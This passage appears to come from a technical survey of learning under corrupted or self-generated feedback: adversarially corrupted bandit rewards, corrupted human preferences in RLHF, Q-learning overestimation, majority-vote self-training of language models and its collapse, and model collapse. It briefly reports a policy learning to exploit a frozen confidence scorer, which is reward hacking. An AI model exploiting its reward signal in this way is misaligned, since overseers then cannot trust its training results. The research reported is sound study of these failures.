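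The overconfident person, too, needs both to vary their effort and to treat their ability as unknown. If they switched evenly between efforts of 0.5 and 1.5 without questioning their belief about their ability, they would still estimate a return of about 0.81. If they treated ability as unknown, they could work out both ability and the return from the same results, because ability affects output equally at every level of effort, while the return matters more at higher levels.

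A learner may also have reason to avoid exploring. If its actions change only what it knows, it never expects the information it gains to leave it worse off, setting aside any immediate loss from the trial. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) shows that experimenting can have negative value when actions also change the learner's circumstances, such as a person's savings.

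Exploration cannot correct errors in the reports themselves, such as option B's hidden failures in the two-option example. Correcting them requires an outside check or some knowledge of the errors, such as a corruption budget.

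## Learning when the total corruption is limited

A learner without an outside check can still recover if the total amount of false feedback is limited. The theory starts from the stochastic bandit problem, in which a learner chooses one of $K$ options, called arms, in each of $T$ rounds. Each arm's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and come from a fixed distribution. An arm's gap $\Delta$ is the difference between the best arm's average true reward and its own. In the two-option example, A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, so B's gap is 0.1.

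Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, added an attacker to this problem. In each round, the attacker sees the true rewards of all the arms, the learner's past choices and the probability that it will now choose each arm. The attacker can then change any of the rewards before the learner chooses. If $\dot r_t(a)$ is the true reward of arm $a$ in round $t$ and $\hat r_t(a)$ is the reward after the change, the total corruption is

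$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \big|\hat r_t(a) - \dot r_t(a)\big|.$$

Each round adds to the total corruption the largest change made to any arm's reward, even if the learner chooses a different arm. One example of corruption is click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly runs searches that bring up a certain advertisement and never clicks on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular.

### How a few false rewards can hide the best arm

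Active arm elimination, a standard bandit algorithm, tries all the arms in turn. After $n$ trials of an arm, it assumes the true average lies within $\sqrt{\log(2KT/\delta)/n}$ of the observed one, where $\delta$ is an accepted chance of error. When the intervals around two arms no longer overlap, it permanently drops the lower arm.

Suppose the learner has a million rounds and accepts a 5% chance of error. An attacker turns each of A's early successes into a failure. After about 290 trials of each option, A's observed success rate is 0% and B's is about 50%, so the learner drops A permanently. The attacker can then stop, having changed only about 175 rewards. Over the rest of the run, the learner gets about 100,000 fewer successes from B than it would have from A.

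Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms do not drop arms. In each round, they choose the arm with the highest sum of average reward and uncertainty bonus. The bonus is commonly $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, where $t$ is the round and $n$ is the number of times the arm has been tried. It grows slowly while an arm goes untried, so the learner occasionally returns to A. But if A keeps failing, the learner tries it only about 110 times in a million rounds. The attacker can hide every success in those trials by changing about 65 rewards, and the learner again loses about 100,000 successes. However, the attacker must keep corrupting A's rewards, because a few uncorrupted trials would bring the learner back to A.

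A learner that is given a limit on $C$ can guard against corruption by widening its intervals. Changes that add up to $C$ can move an average of $n$ rewards by at most $C/n$, so Lykouris and colleagues add $C/n$ to the width of each interval. The learner then keeps the best arm with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a limit of 175, the learner in the example keeps A despite the attack and drops B after about 16,000 trials of each option, losing about 1,600 successes in the process. The wider intervals also slow the learner when no rewards are corrupted. It then needs about 13,400 trials of each option, compared with 7,300 for the ordinary algorithm.

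### The layered algorithm

Lykouris and colleagues also give an algorithm that does not require $C$ as an input. It runs about $\log_2 T$ copies of arm elimination, called layers, each with its own records. In every round, the learner picks layer 2 with probability 1/4, layer 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, and layer 1 otherwise. The chosen layer plays whichever of its remaining arms it has tried least.

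The attacker doesn't know which layer the learner will pick, so a layer that runs in one round out of 1,024 receives only about 1/1,024 of the corruption. The higher layers, which run less often, therefore learn slowly but reliably. When a layer drops an arm, all the faster layers drop it too.

Suppose an attacker changes 1,000 rewards, enough to make layer 1 drop A in the two-option example. The learner now mostly plays B. But layer 10 receives less than one false reward on average, so when it has enough data it drops B, which also removes B from layers 1 to 9. Layer 1 then has no arms left. When the learner picks an empty layer, it plays an arm from the lowest layer that still has one, and the only arm left is A. A faster layer may correct the mistake sooner, but the guarantee relies on layer 10.

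With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{K C \log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log(KT/\delta),$$

where $a^*$ is the best arm. The part without $C$ is the cost of telling the arms apart when the rewards are honest, and it is only a factor of $\log T$ worse than for an ordinary algorithm. The part with $C$ reflects the wait for a layer slow enough to be reliable. It contains $K$ because that layer has to divide its few rounds between all the arms.

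### The epoch algorithm

In the layered algorithm, corruption multiplies the cost of learning. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this with an added cost. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm. It works in epochs, each typically about four times as long as the one before:

1. The learner starts an epoch with an estimated gap for each arm, which is 1 for every arm in the first epoch.
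2. It plans to try each arm $\lambda/(\text{estimated gap})^2$ times, where $\lambda$ is a large constant, and chooses arms at random in these proportions.
3. At the end of epoch $m$, it compares each arm's average with a cautious estimate of the best arm's average. The difference becomes the arm's new estimated gap, with a minimum of $2^{-m}$.
4. It discards the rewards from this epoch and starts the next one.

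For example, an arm with an estimated gap of 1/16 gets $256\lambda$ trials in the next epoch, while an arm with an estimated gap of 1/2 gets $4\lambda$. With only these two arms, the one that looks bad still gets about 1.5% of the trials. If the attacker made it look bad and has since stopped, these trials reveal its true quality, and the old false rewards no longer count.

The random choices also force the attacker to change rewards by more in total. The attacker can't tell when the learner will try A, so hiding A's advantage of 0.1 takes an average change of at least 0.1 per round over the whole epoch. If the attack succeeds, the learner may lose up to 0.1 per round in the next epoch. Because that epoch is only a few times longer, the learner's loss is at most a few times the total change the attacker made. With ordinary arm elimination, changing 175 rewards had caused a loss of 100,000.

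With probability at least $1-\delta$, BARBAR's regret is at most of the order of

$$KC + \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\,\log\!\Big(\frac{K\log T}{\delta}\Big).$$

The sum is again the reward lost while learning from honest rewards. The factor $K$ in the first term comes from an attack that makes all the arms look equally good in one epoch. In the next epoch, the learner then gives every arm as many trials as it would normally give the best one, which makes that epoch about $K$ times as long as usual. The proof also uses large constants. In the two-option example $\lambda$ is about 9,000, so the bound is of little use for short runs.

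In *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, Hu and Chen (2025) removed the factor $K$ by fixing the length of each epoch in advance, so an attacker can no longer lengthen it. The arms that look worse get about as many trials as in BARBAR, and the apparent best arm gets the rest. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) reaches a bound of order $\log T + C$ with a different method.

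The table compares the bounds without constants or logarithms. The last column applies them to ten arms, nine with a gap of 0.1, and $C = 1{,}000$. These figures show the bounds' relative sizes and do not predict actual losses.

| Algorithm | Needs to know $C$? | Regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with wider intervals | Yes | $KC + \sum 1/\Delta$ | about 10,000 |
| Layers (Lykouris and colleagues) | No | $KC \sum 1/\Delta$ | 900,000 |
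| Epochs (Gupta and colleagues) | No | $KC + \sum 1/\Delta$ | about 10,000 |
| Fixed epochs (Hu and Chen) | No | $C + \sum 1/\Delta$ | about 1,100 |

### Why the loss must grow with C

In the worst case, any algorithm's regret is at least proportional to $C$. Gupta and colleagues prove this with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. In each of the first $2C$ rounds, the attacker tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads, so the expected corruption is $C$. Both arms then give 1 half the time in these rounds, so the learner cannot tell them apart, even if it knows $C$, and on average it chooses the wrong one $C$ times.

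This limit applies when regret is measured in true rewards. An older algorithm, Exp3, keeps its regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ however large $C$ is, but only if the altered rewards count as real. In the coin-toss example, Exp3 would make up for the true rewards it loses with the false ones it gains. This guarantee doesn't help when the altered rewards are fake reviews or fraudulent clicks.

### Corruption that continues

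A persistent bias has no fixed budget. If an attacker can falsify a share $\varepsilon$ of all rewards, $C$ can grow as $\varepsilon T$, and even the best of these bounds becomes

$$\varepsilon T + \sum \frac{1}{\Delta}.$$

The regret may now grow in proportion to time, just as it does for a learner that never finds the best arm.

For example, the reporter who hides a quarter of B's failures adds 0.125 to $C$ per round, or 1,250 over 10,000 rounds. A learner that chooses B in every round has a regret of only 1,000, so it satisfies the bound without ever returning to A.

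The guarantee is more useful if the corruption is small compared with the gap. If the attacker falsifies 2% of the rewards at random times, each option's average moves by at most two points. A still leads B by at least six points, and a learner that keeps trying both options will find that A is better. Gupta and colleagues analyse corruption at a constant random rate as a shift in each option's average. If the shift is too small to change which option looks best, the learner recovers even while the bias continues.

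If the corruption stops, the learner can recover without knowing when it stopped. Gupta and colleagues suggest restarting arm elimination from scratch at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the false rewards end after 1,000 rounds, the restart at round 1,024 uses only uncorrupted data. The total regret is on the order of $C + \sum 1/\Delta$, up to logarithmic factors, where $C$ is now the length of the corrupted period.

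### Sequential decisions

In reinforcement learning with many states, a false reward in one state can also affect the estimated values of the states that lead to it. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) study a learner that receives a false reward with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step. The false reward can be any number and can depend on the state and action.

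The algorithm keeps all the rewards it has received for each action in each state. It uses half of these rewards to set cut-offs for extreme values, then averages the rewards in the other half that fall within the cut-offs. If the average still lies outside a plausible range, the algorithm replaces it with zero. It then uses the result in an ordinary Q-learning update.

After $T$ steps, the error in the estimated values is at most of the order of

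$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\lambda_{\min}(1-\gamma)},$$

leaving out logarithms and other factors in the first term. Here $\sigma$ limits the size and spread of the honest rewards, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda_{\min}$ is how often the learner tries the rarest combination of state and action. The first term disappears with more data and the second does not. Maity and Mitra prove that no method can avoid an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$.

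The square root arises because genuine rewards can occasionally be very large. A reward of $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ that occurs with probability $\varepsilon$ raises the average by $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ without making the spread much larger than $\sigma$. The learner can't tell whether such rewards are genuine or corrupted. With $\sigma = 1$ and 1% corruption, the average reward is therefore uncertain by about 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.99, errors of that size can add up to an error of about 10 in a state's value.

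If the true rewards do not vary, the learner can recover completely even while the corruption continues. For example, if an action's true reward is always 0.7 and 40% of the reports are false, the median report will still be 0.7 once there are enough reports. Using the median requires most reports to be accurate for every action in every state, so it would not help the household robot whose sensor gives only false reports in the shower.

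Maity and Mitra also need an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ and assume that the learner's behaviour during training covers every action in every state. A learner that avoided states with bad reports would violate this assumption. In other work, the attacker can change which states actions lead to as well as the rewards they give. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T} + C$ for that problem, which again becomes linear in time if the corruption continues at a constant rate.

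### Corrupted preferences

In each round of a duelling bandit, the learner chooses two options and finds out only which one won. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) assumes that one option beats each of the others more than half the time. Under this assumption, its algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ whenever the total corruption also does.

Robustness to corruption can increase regret when the feedback is uncorrupted. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) analyses an existing duelling algorithm under an unknown amount of corruption. In the settings the paper covers, the algorithm has regret of at least order $T^{3/4}$ on some problems, even without corruption. Over a million rounds, that is about 32,000, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

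*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) applies the corruption budget to online RLHF. In each of $K$ episodes (here $K$ counts episodes, not arms), the learner carries out a sequence of actions and a person compares the result with a fixed reference. An attacker sees the person's answer and can reverse it, at most $C$ times in total. The learner knows an upper limit on $C$ and assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features.

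An answer about an unfamiliar kind of behaviour has a large influence on the estimated reward, because there are few other answers to outweigh it. Ni and Lai therefore give such answers less weight. The learner sets each weight before it sees the answer, so reversing the answer can't change its weight. The learner then chooses a policy that would be good under an optimistic but plausible estimate of the reward, which leads it to explore.

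Their learner tries to improve the average reward in the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. When it knows how its actions affect the world, the main terms of its regret are

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

where $\kappa$ is a lower limit on how strongly a difference in reward affects people's choices. With $\alpha = 1$, the learner cares about the ordinary average. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first term is about three times as large and the second ten times. Corruption does more harm to a cautious learner because a reversed answer about one of the worst outcomes can count up to ten times as much.

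More evaluators reduce random error but not necessarily corruption. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers $M$ sources that each judge every episode. A source's probability of preferring one result may differ from the ideal probability, but these differences must total at most $\omega$ over $K$ episodes. The paper achieves regret of order $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$ and proves that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

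With 10,000 episodes, four sources and $\omega = 50$, both terms equal 50, ignoring constants. Using 100 sources would reduce the first term to 10 but leave the second at 50, because all the sources may be wrong in the same way. Pooling the answers as if they were unbiased can be much worse, with regret up to order $\omega\sqrt{K}$, or 5,000 here.

Shi and colleagues describe the mismatches between sources as persistent, but their limit on the total mismatch still excludes most persistent biases. If a source's probabilities are off by 0.05 in each of $K$ episodes, $\omega$ is $0.05K$ and the regret bound is again linear in $K$.

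A learner limited to a fixed dataset cannot explore to fill its gaps. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mandal and colleagues in which an attacker corrupts a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons in such a dataset. The study's guarantees require coverage, which means the data must contain enough information about the behaviour of the policies the learner needs to judge. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies the multi-agent version of this problem.

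### Mistakes that nobody reports

The online algorithms recover because they keep receiving feedback about the options they have misjudged. Paul Christiano (2016), in *Handling adversarial errors*, argues that a learner's mistakes cannot be limited without this continued feedback, even if the feedback is always correct. If developers train a system for a month and then stop its learning, there is no such limit, because the system can repeat the same bad decision indefinitely.

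The limit on mistakes is weaker when feedback is occasional. If people check a random 1% of decisions, they correct on average one bad decision in 100, so a guarantee of at most ten corrected mistakes still allows about 1,000 bad decisions.

Christiano gives an example in which the wait is much longer. A learner must say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the overseer asks the same question about each half of the range and rewards the learner if the answers are consistent. The overseer then picks one half at random and repeats the process until one number is left, which the overseer checks by hand. Suppose the learner wrongly believes that 1 is prime and is right about every other number. Its answer for the whole range is wrong, but all its answers are consistent, so the overseer finds the error only when the check reaches the number 1, which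 happens about once in 8,000 attempts. Christiano concludes that overseers need a way to direct feedback to the cases most likely to surprise the learner.

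## Learners that train on their own estimates and labels

The overseer in Christiano's example mostly checks the learner's answers against one another. Many learning systems go further and use their own current estimates or answers as targets for the next round of training. An error in the current estimates can then carry over into the next ones.

Whether the error grows depends on how much of it survives each round. Suppose that a round carries over a multiple $g$ of the existing error and adds a new error $b$:

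$$e_{k+1} = g\,e_k + b.$$

If $g$ is between 0 and 1, the error settles at $b/(1-g)$, which is $2b$ for $g = 0.5$ and $100b$ for $g = 0.99$. If $g$ is above 1, even a small error keeps growing.

### Overestimated values in Q-learning

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. When the action brings a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the learner updates its estimate with a learning rate $\eta$ and a discount factor $\gamma$:

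$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The reward $r$ is the only part of the target that comes from outside the learner. The rest is the learner's own estimate of the value of the best action in the next state. Training on such estimates is called bootstrapping.

Taking the maximum of the estimated action values makes the learner's target too high on average, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose a state has ten actions, all worth zero, and the learner's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54, because the learner picks whichever action has the highest error. Thrun and Schwartz described this problem in 1993.

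If every state is like this, each target carries over the excess from the next state and adds its own. With $b = 1.54$ and $g = \gamma = 0.99$, the excess settles at about 150, although the true value of every action is zero.

In a small problem, where the learner stores a separate value estimate for each action in each state, the random errors average out with enough experience and the excess in the estimates disappears. A neural network has to estimate values for states that were rare or absent in its training data, so some errors remain.

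Overestimating the value of actions can harm a learner because real errors are uneven and can change how it ranks those actions. If every estimate were too high by the same amount in every state, the ranking would stay the same and the error would do no harm. In 2015, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found that the value estimates of a deep Q-learning program playing Atari games were often far too high, and that in some games its scores fell as the estimates rose.

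### How far value errors can spread

A standard worst-case bound applies when each round of updates computes every value to within $\varepsilon$ of the exact update from the previous round's values. Discounting shrinks the old error by the factor $\gamma$ each round, so the error in the values settles at no more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

The learner then acts on these values. It may overrate a poor action by that amount and underrate the best one by as much, so a single choice can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If it makes such a mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to

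$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps the learner looks ahead. It is squared in the bound because errors build up first in the values and then in behaviour. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is $20{,}000\,\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100 in total, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.005. Errors rarely combine this badly, but Scherrer and Lesner showed in 2012 that the squared factor can't be avoided in the worst case if the learner ends up following one fixed policy.

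### Learning from a fixed dataset

A learner that chooses its own actions can correct many of its overestimates. It tries the overrated action, receives less reward than it predicted, and lowers its estimate. An offline learner has only a fixed dataset, so it can't try actions to check its estimates.

In 2019, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained two learners at the same time with the same algorithm and the same data, but only the first chose the actions that produced the data. The second learned much worse policies because it couldn't try the actions whose value it overestimated and correct its estimates.

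More data of the same kind would not have solved the problem. Suppose a dataset contains only one of a state's ten actions, with enough examples for the learner to know that the action is worth zero. The other nine are also worth zero, but the network's estimates of their values have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate still averages about 1.5, almost as much as before, and adding examples of the first action does not lower it.

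Keeping two sets of estimates learned from different experience can limit the damage. Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) uses one set to pick the action with the highest estimate and the other to value it, so an overestimate in the first set doesn't enter the target. This can make the target too low. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary maximum averages 1.20. The double estimate averages 0.76, because the first set picks the wrong action 24% of the time.

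Other methods are deliberately pessimistic. In 2018, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proposed training on the lower of two networks' value estimates. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the estimated values of actions that the dataset doesn't contain. In 2021, Jin, Yang and Wang proved that a suitable penalty for uncertainty limits how far the learner falls short of the best policy, and that this limit depends only on how uncertain the data leave the path that policy would take. The data therefore need to cover good behaviour, but not everything else. If they don't contain the good action, a pessimistic learner keeps avoiding it.

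Even with these methods, learning is still harder when a task requires looking far ahead. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained offline learners on datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size. Many existing algorithms stopped improving well below the best possible performance, and shortening the chain of bootstrapped estimates helped substantially.

GRPO avoids this chain because it needs no estimates of future reward. In RLVR, the model still trains on its own errors when it supplies the labels.

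### Pseudo-labels and the five-voter threshold

In self-training, a model labels data and then trains on these pseudo-labels. This reinforces the model's mistakes, an effect researchers call confirmation bias. Unlike the teacher in Rabin and Schrag's model, who misreads outside evidence, a self-training model produces the evidence itself.

Suppose that a model answers a certain type of yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.6. If it answers each question five times independently, the majority is right with probability

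$$10\,(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5\,(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.68.$$

If the model then learns to give the majority's answer, its accuracy rises to 0.68. A second round raises it to 0.81 and a third to 0.95. A model that starts at 0.40 falls to 0.32, then 0.19, then 0.05. Near 0.5, each round multiplies the distance from 0.5 by almost 1.9, so this loop has a $g$ above 1 in both directions.

Both models agree with themselves more after every round, so this agreement doesn't distinguish them or show whether their answers are right.

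When a question has many possible answers, the correct one wins the vote if it is more common than any single wrong answer. It can win with 20% of the votes if the rest are spread across many different answers.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways the vote can fail. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample of answers may by chance favor a different one. Taking more votes per question reduces only the second error. Adding more questions doesn't remove the first, which behaves like the persistent biases described in earlier sections.

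### Majority votes as rewards

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a language model according to a vote among its own answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. Each response earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO trains the model on 32 of the responses. The researchers trained models on each test's questions without the answer key, then measured their accuracy on the same questions.

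| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before | After | Llama-3.1-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard competition problems) | 12.9% | 40.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| AMC (easier competition problems) | 35.6% | 68.1% | 23.3% | 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% | 30.8% | 34.1% |

Part of the gain may come from shorter responses that fit within the token limit, rather than from better mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of the original responses were probably cut off before they reached an answer. On the hardest questions, where responses shrank less, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

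The method works on AIME even though only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start. At that point, 92% of the rewards were still correct, because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of all responses. When the label was wrong, a wrong response usually didn't match it and so correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

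The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds because a vote can get most rewards right while rewarding only wrong answers. Suppose that 32 responses to a question contain one correct answer, four copies of the same wrong answer, and 27 other wrong answers that all differ. The vote rewards the four copies and gives the correct response nothing. It still gets 27 of the 32 rewards right, or 84%, even though Youden's J is below zero on this question.

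The scattered answers also weaken the effect of a wrong label, as the advantage gap from the analysis of random errors shows. In this example, the correct response has an average advantage only 0.39 below the wrong ones, so training pushes against it weakly. On a question where ten of the 32 responses agree on the correct answer, the gap is 2.16 in favour of the correct ones. At the start of training, correct labels therefore push the model towards correct answers much more strongly than wrong labels push it away from them.

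This protection fades as more responses repeat the same wrong answer. Once 28 of the 32 do, the gap against the correct response has grown to 2.73. Rad and colleagues note that a verifier's error rates can change as it and the policy develop together. With a majority vote, the error rates must change as the policy does, because the policy's own responses serve as the verifier.

### The rise and fall of majority-vote training

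Experiments with larger training sets have run the loop for longer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked at least as well as rewards based on the true answers. Then accuracy on separate test problems fell while the majority-vote reward continued to rise. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, roughly one pass through the data.

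He et al. explain the rise and fall as sharpening. If the label stays fixed and training includes a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy's odds of giving the majority answer are $e^{1/\beta}$ times the starting model's. The next round starts from the sharpened model and raises the odds again. If the most frequent answer never changes, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

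To test this on single questions, the researchers sampled 1,024 responses per step so that chance would hardly affect the vote. On one question, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth, 91.1% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. On the other three questions they tracked, the share ended between 98.5% and 99.4%, and the winning answer never changed.

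Zuo and colleagues found that a small Qwen model's final accuracy on AMC was more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy. A model could never do better than its first majority vote if every question behaved as the proof describes, but the proof considers one question at a time and assumes a stable majority. When one network handles all the questions, what it learns from one can change its most common answer to another.

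He and colleagues observed a helpful effect of this kind. They trained a model separately on each of six problems where its most confident answer was usually wrong. While the model grew more confident in those errors, it also learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. These two problems may make the result look better than it is, because the researchers already knew that the model's most confident answers to them were usually correct.

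Tuning the training settings did not prevent the collapse. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed it by only about 40 steps, which fits the formula, since a penalty this weak allows the odds to rise by a factor of $e^{200}$. Runs that took more votes collapsed sooner. Those with 32 responses per question collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass. More votes make the result less random, so training follows the majority more consistently, including where it is wrong. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

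Gupta and Joshi cite another study that found the same pattern, in which the accuracy of the model's responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its training reward rose.

### Damage that average accuracy hides

A model can lose the ability to solve some problems while its average score improves. Suppose it answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 20% of the time, and one wrong answer to the second question is more common than the correct one. If sharpening makes the model always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 100% on the first question and falls to zero on the second. Average accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, but the model no longer produces the correct answer to the second question, so later training can't reinforce it.

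*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how correct answers disappear in this way during training. Gupta and Joshi report that the paper's three models together lost 21.6% of the problems and learned only 0.7%, while the models' average accuracy stayed level or rose.

Several methods try to extract a better label from the same responses. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority vote discards most of the information in the responses, such as whether the vote was narrow or unanimous. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, weight each vote by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps and divide the responses into subgroups to keep some variety. Such methods can help where the model's confidence is informative. But Gupta and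 Joshi conclude that methods without an outside signal only delay collapse and can't correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

### Rewarding confidence

A model can also reward itself for confidence without taking a vote. He and colleagues tested four such rewards, and each left its own mark on the responses:

- **Probability** multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so it favours short ones. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, while a hundred tokens at 0.95 give only 0.006. The model learned to write responses that were too brief.
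- **Token-level and trajectory-level entropy** reward low average uncertainty per token. Repeated text is easy to predict, and the model learned to repeat itself.
- **Self-certainty** measures how far the model's prediction of each next token is from a uniform guess, using the KL divergence. Accuracy declined slowly, as it did with the majority vote.

He et al. conclude that every reward of this type eventually collapses. Their appendix reports a partial exception in which self-certainty did not collapse when they added a KL penalty. It stayed stable with any number of responses per question, but brought little improvement. Gupta and Joshi cite other studies with conflicting results on self-certainty. In one, it held for 150 steps when the model being trained did the scoring, but when a frozen copy did the scoring, the policy learned to exploit it near step 100. In longer runs elsewhere,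 self-certainty collapsed.

To see how such training affects individual answers, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its original answer. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong. The wrong answers became right when the model's most confident sampled response was usually correct, even though its default answer was not.

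### Small datasets

Zuo and colleagues got their successful results on small test sets, and training can fail on larger ones. When He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps on random subsets of their data, it remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the trained model's responses had moved about twice as far from the original model's with 512 problems as with 32, measured by KL divergence.

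GRPO may also limit how much the model changes, because once all the responses to a problem agree, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that problem. With 32 problems, the model soon reaches this point on all of them.

Using a small dataset doesn't make the labels more accurate. In one experiment, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, but the model's accuracy on two separate tests had improved, so the gain can't have come from learning correct answers to the training problems. As with the random rewards discussed earlier, training may have improved how the model formats its answers or led it to use methods it had already learned.

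### Training on generated data

A related loop occurs when text generated by one model becomes training data for the next. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the output of the last. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, the model's performance declined only slightly.

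Errors can accumulate this way even without a neural network. Suppose someone estimates an average from 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a typical error of 0.1. They then generate 100 artificial measurements around the estimate, with the same standard deviation, average those, and repeat. Each generation adds an independent error of typical size 0.1, so after 100 generations the typical error is 1.0.

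Rare events disappear too. A phrase that makes up 1% of the data is missing from a random sample of 100 items 37% of the time. If the next model learns only from that sample, neither it nor the models trained on its output will produce the phrase.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues reply that developers rarely delete their old data. If each generation adds its artificial measurements to all the earlier ones, the batch of generation $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the total. Its error therefore counts for only $1/i$, and the variance of the estimate is at most

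$$\frac{1}{100}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots\right) = \frac{1}{100}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

The typical error then never exceeds 0.13, no matter how many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound with the same factor for linear regression. In experiments with models of text, images and molecules, performance got worse when generated data replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the old data.

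The reply holds for random errors, but systematic errors behave differently. Suppose each generation's output is too high by 0.1, perhaps because people prefer to publish results that look impressive. If new data replace the old, the estimate is 9.9 too high after 99 further generations. If new data are added to the old, it is only 0.42 too high, but the error keeps growing slowly because the original measurements make up a shrinking share of the total. If half of the data in every round are genuine, the error settles at 0.1. For systematic errors like this one, the share of genuine data matters more than whether the original measurements are kept.

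*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter standard, which is whether a model keeps improving as its dataset grows. It shows that for regression models, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop that improvement. This doesn't contradict the bound of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error can stay small without going to zero. Much of the dispute comes from the word "collapse", for which *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) counts eight definitions.

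### Loops that improve and loops that decay

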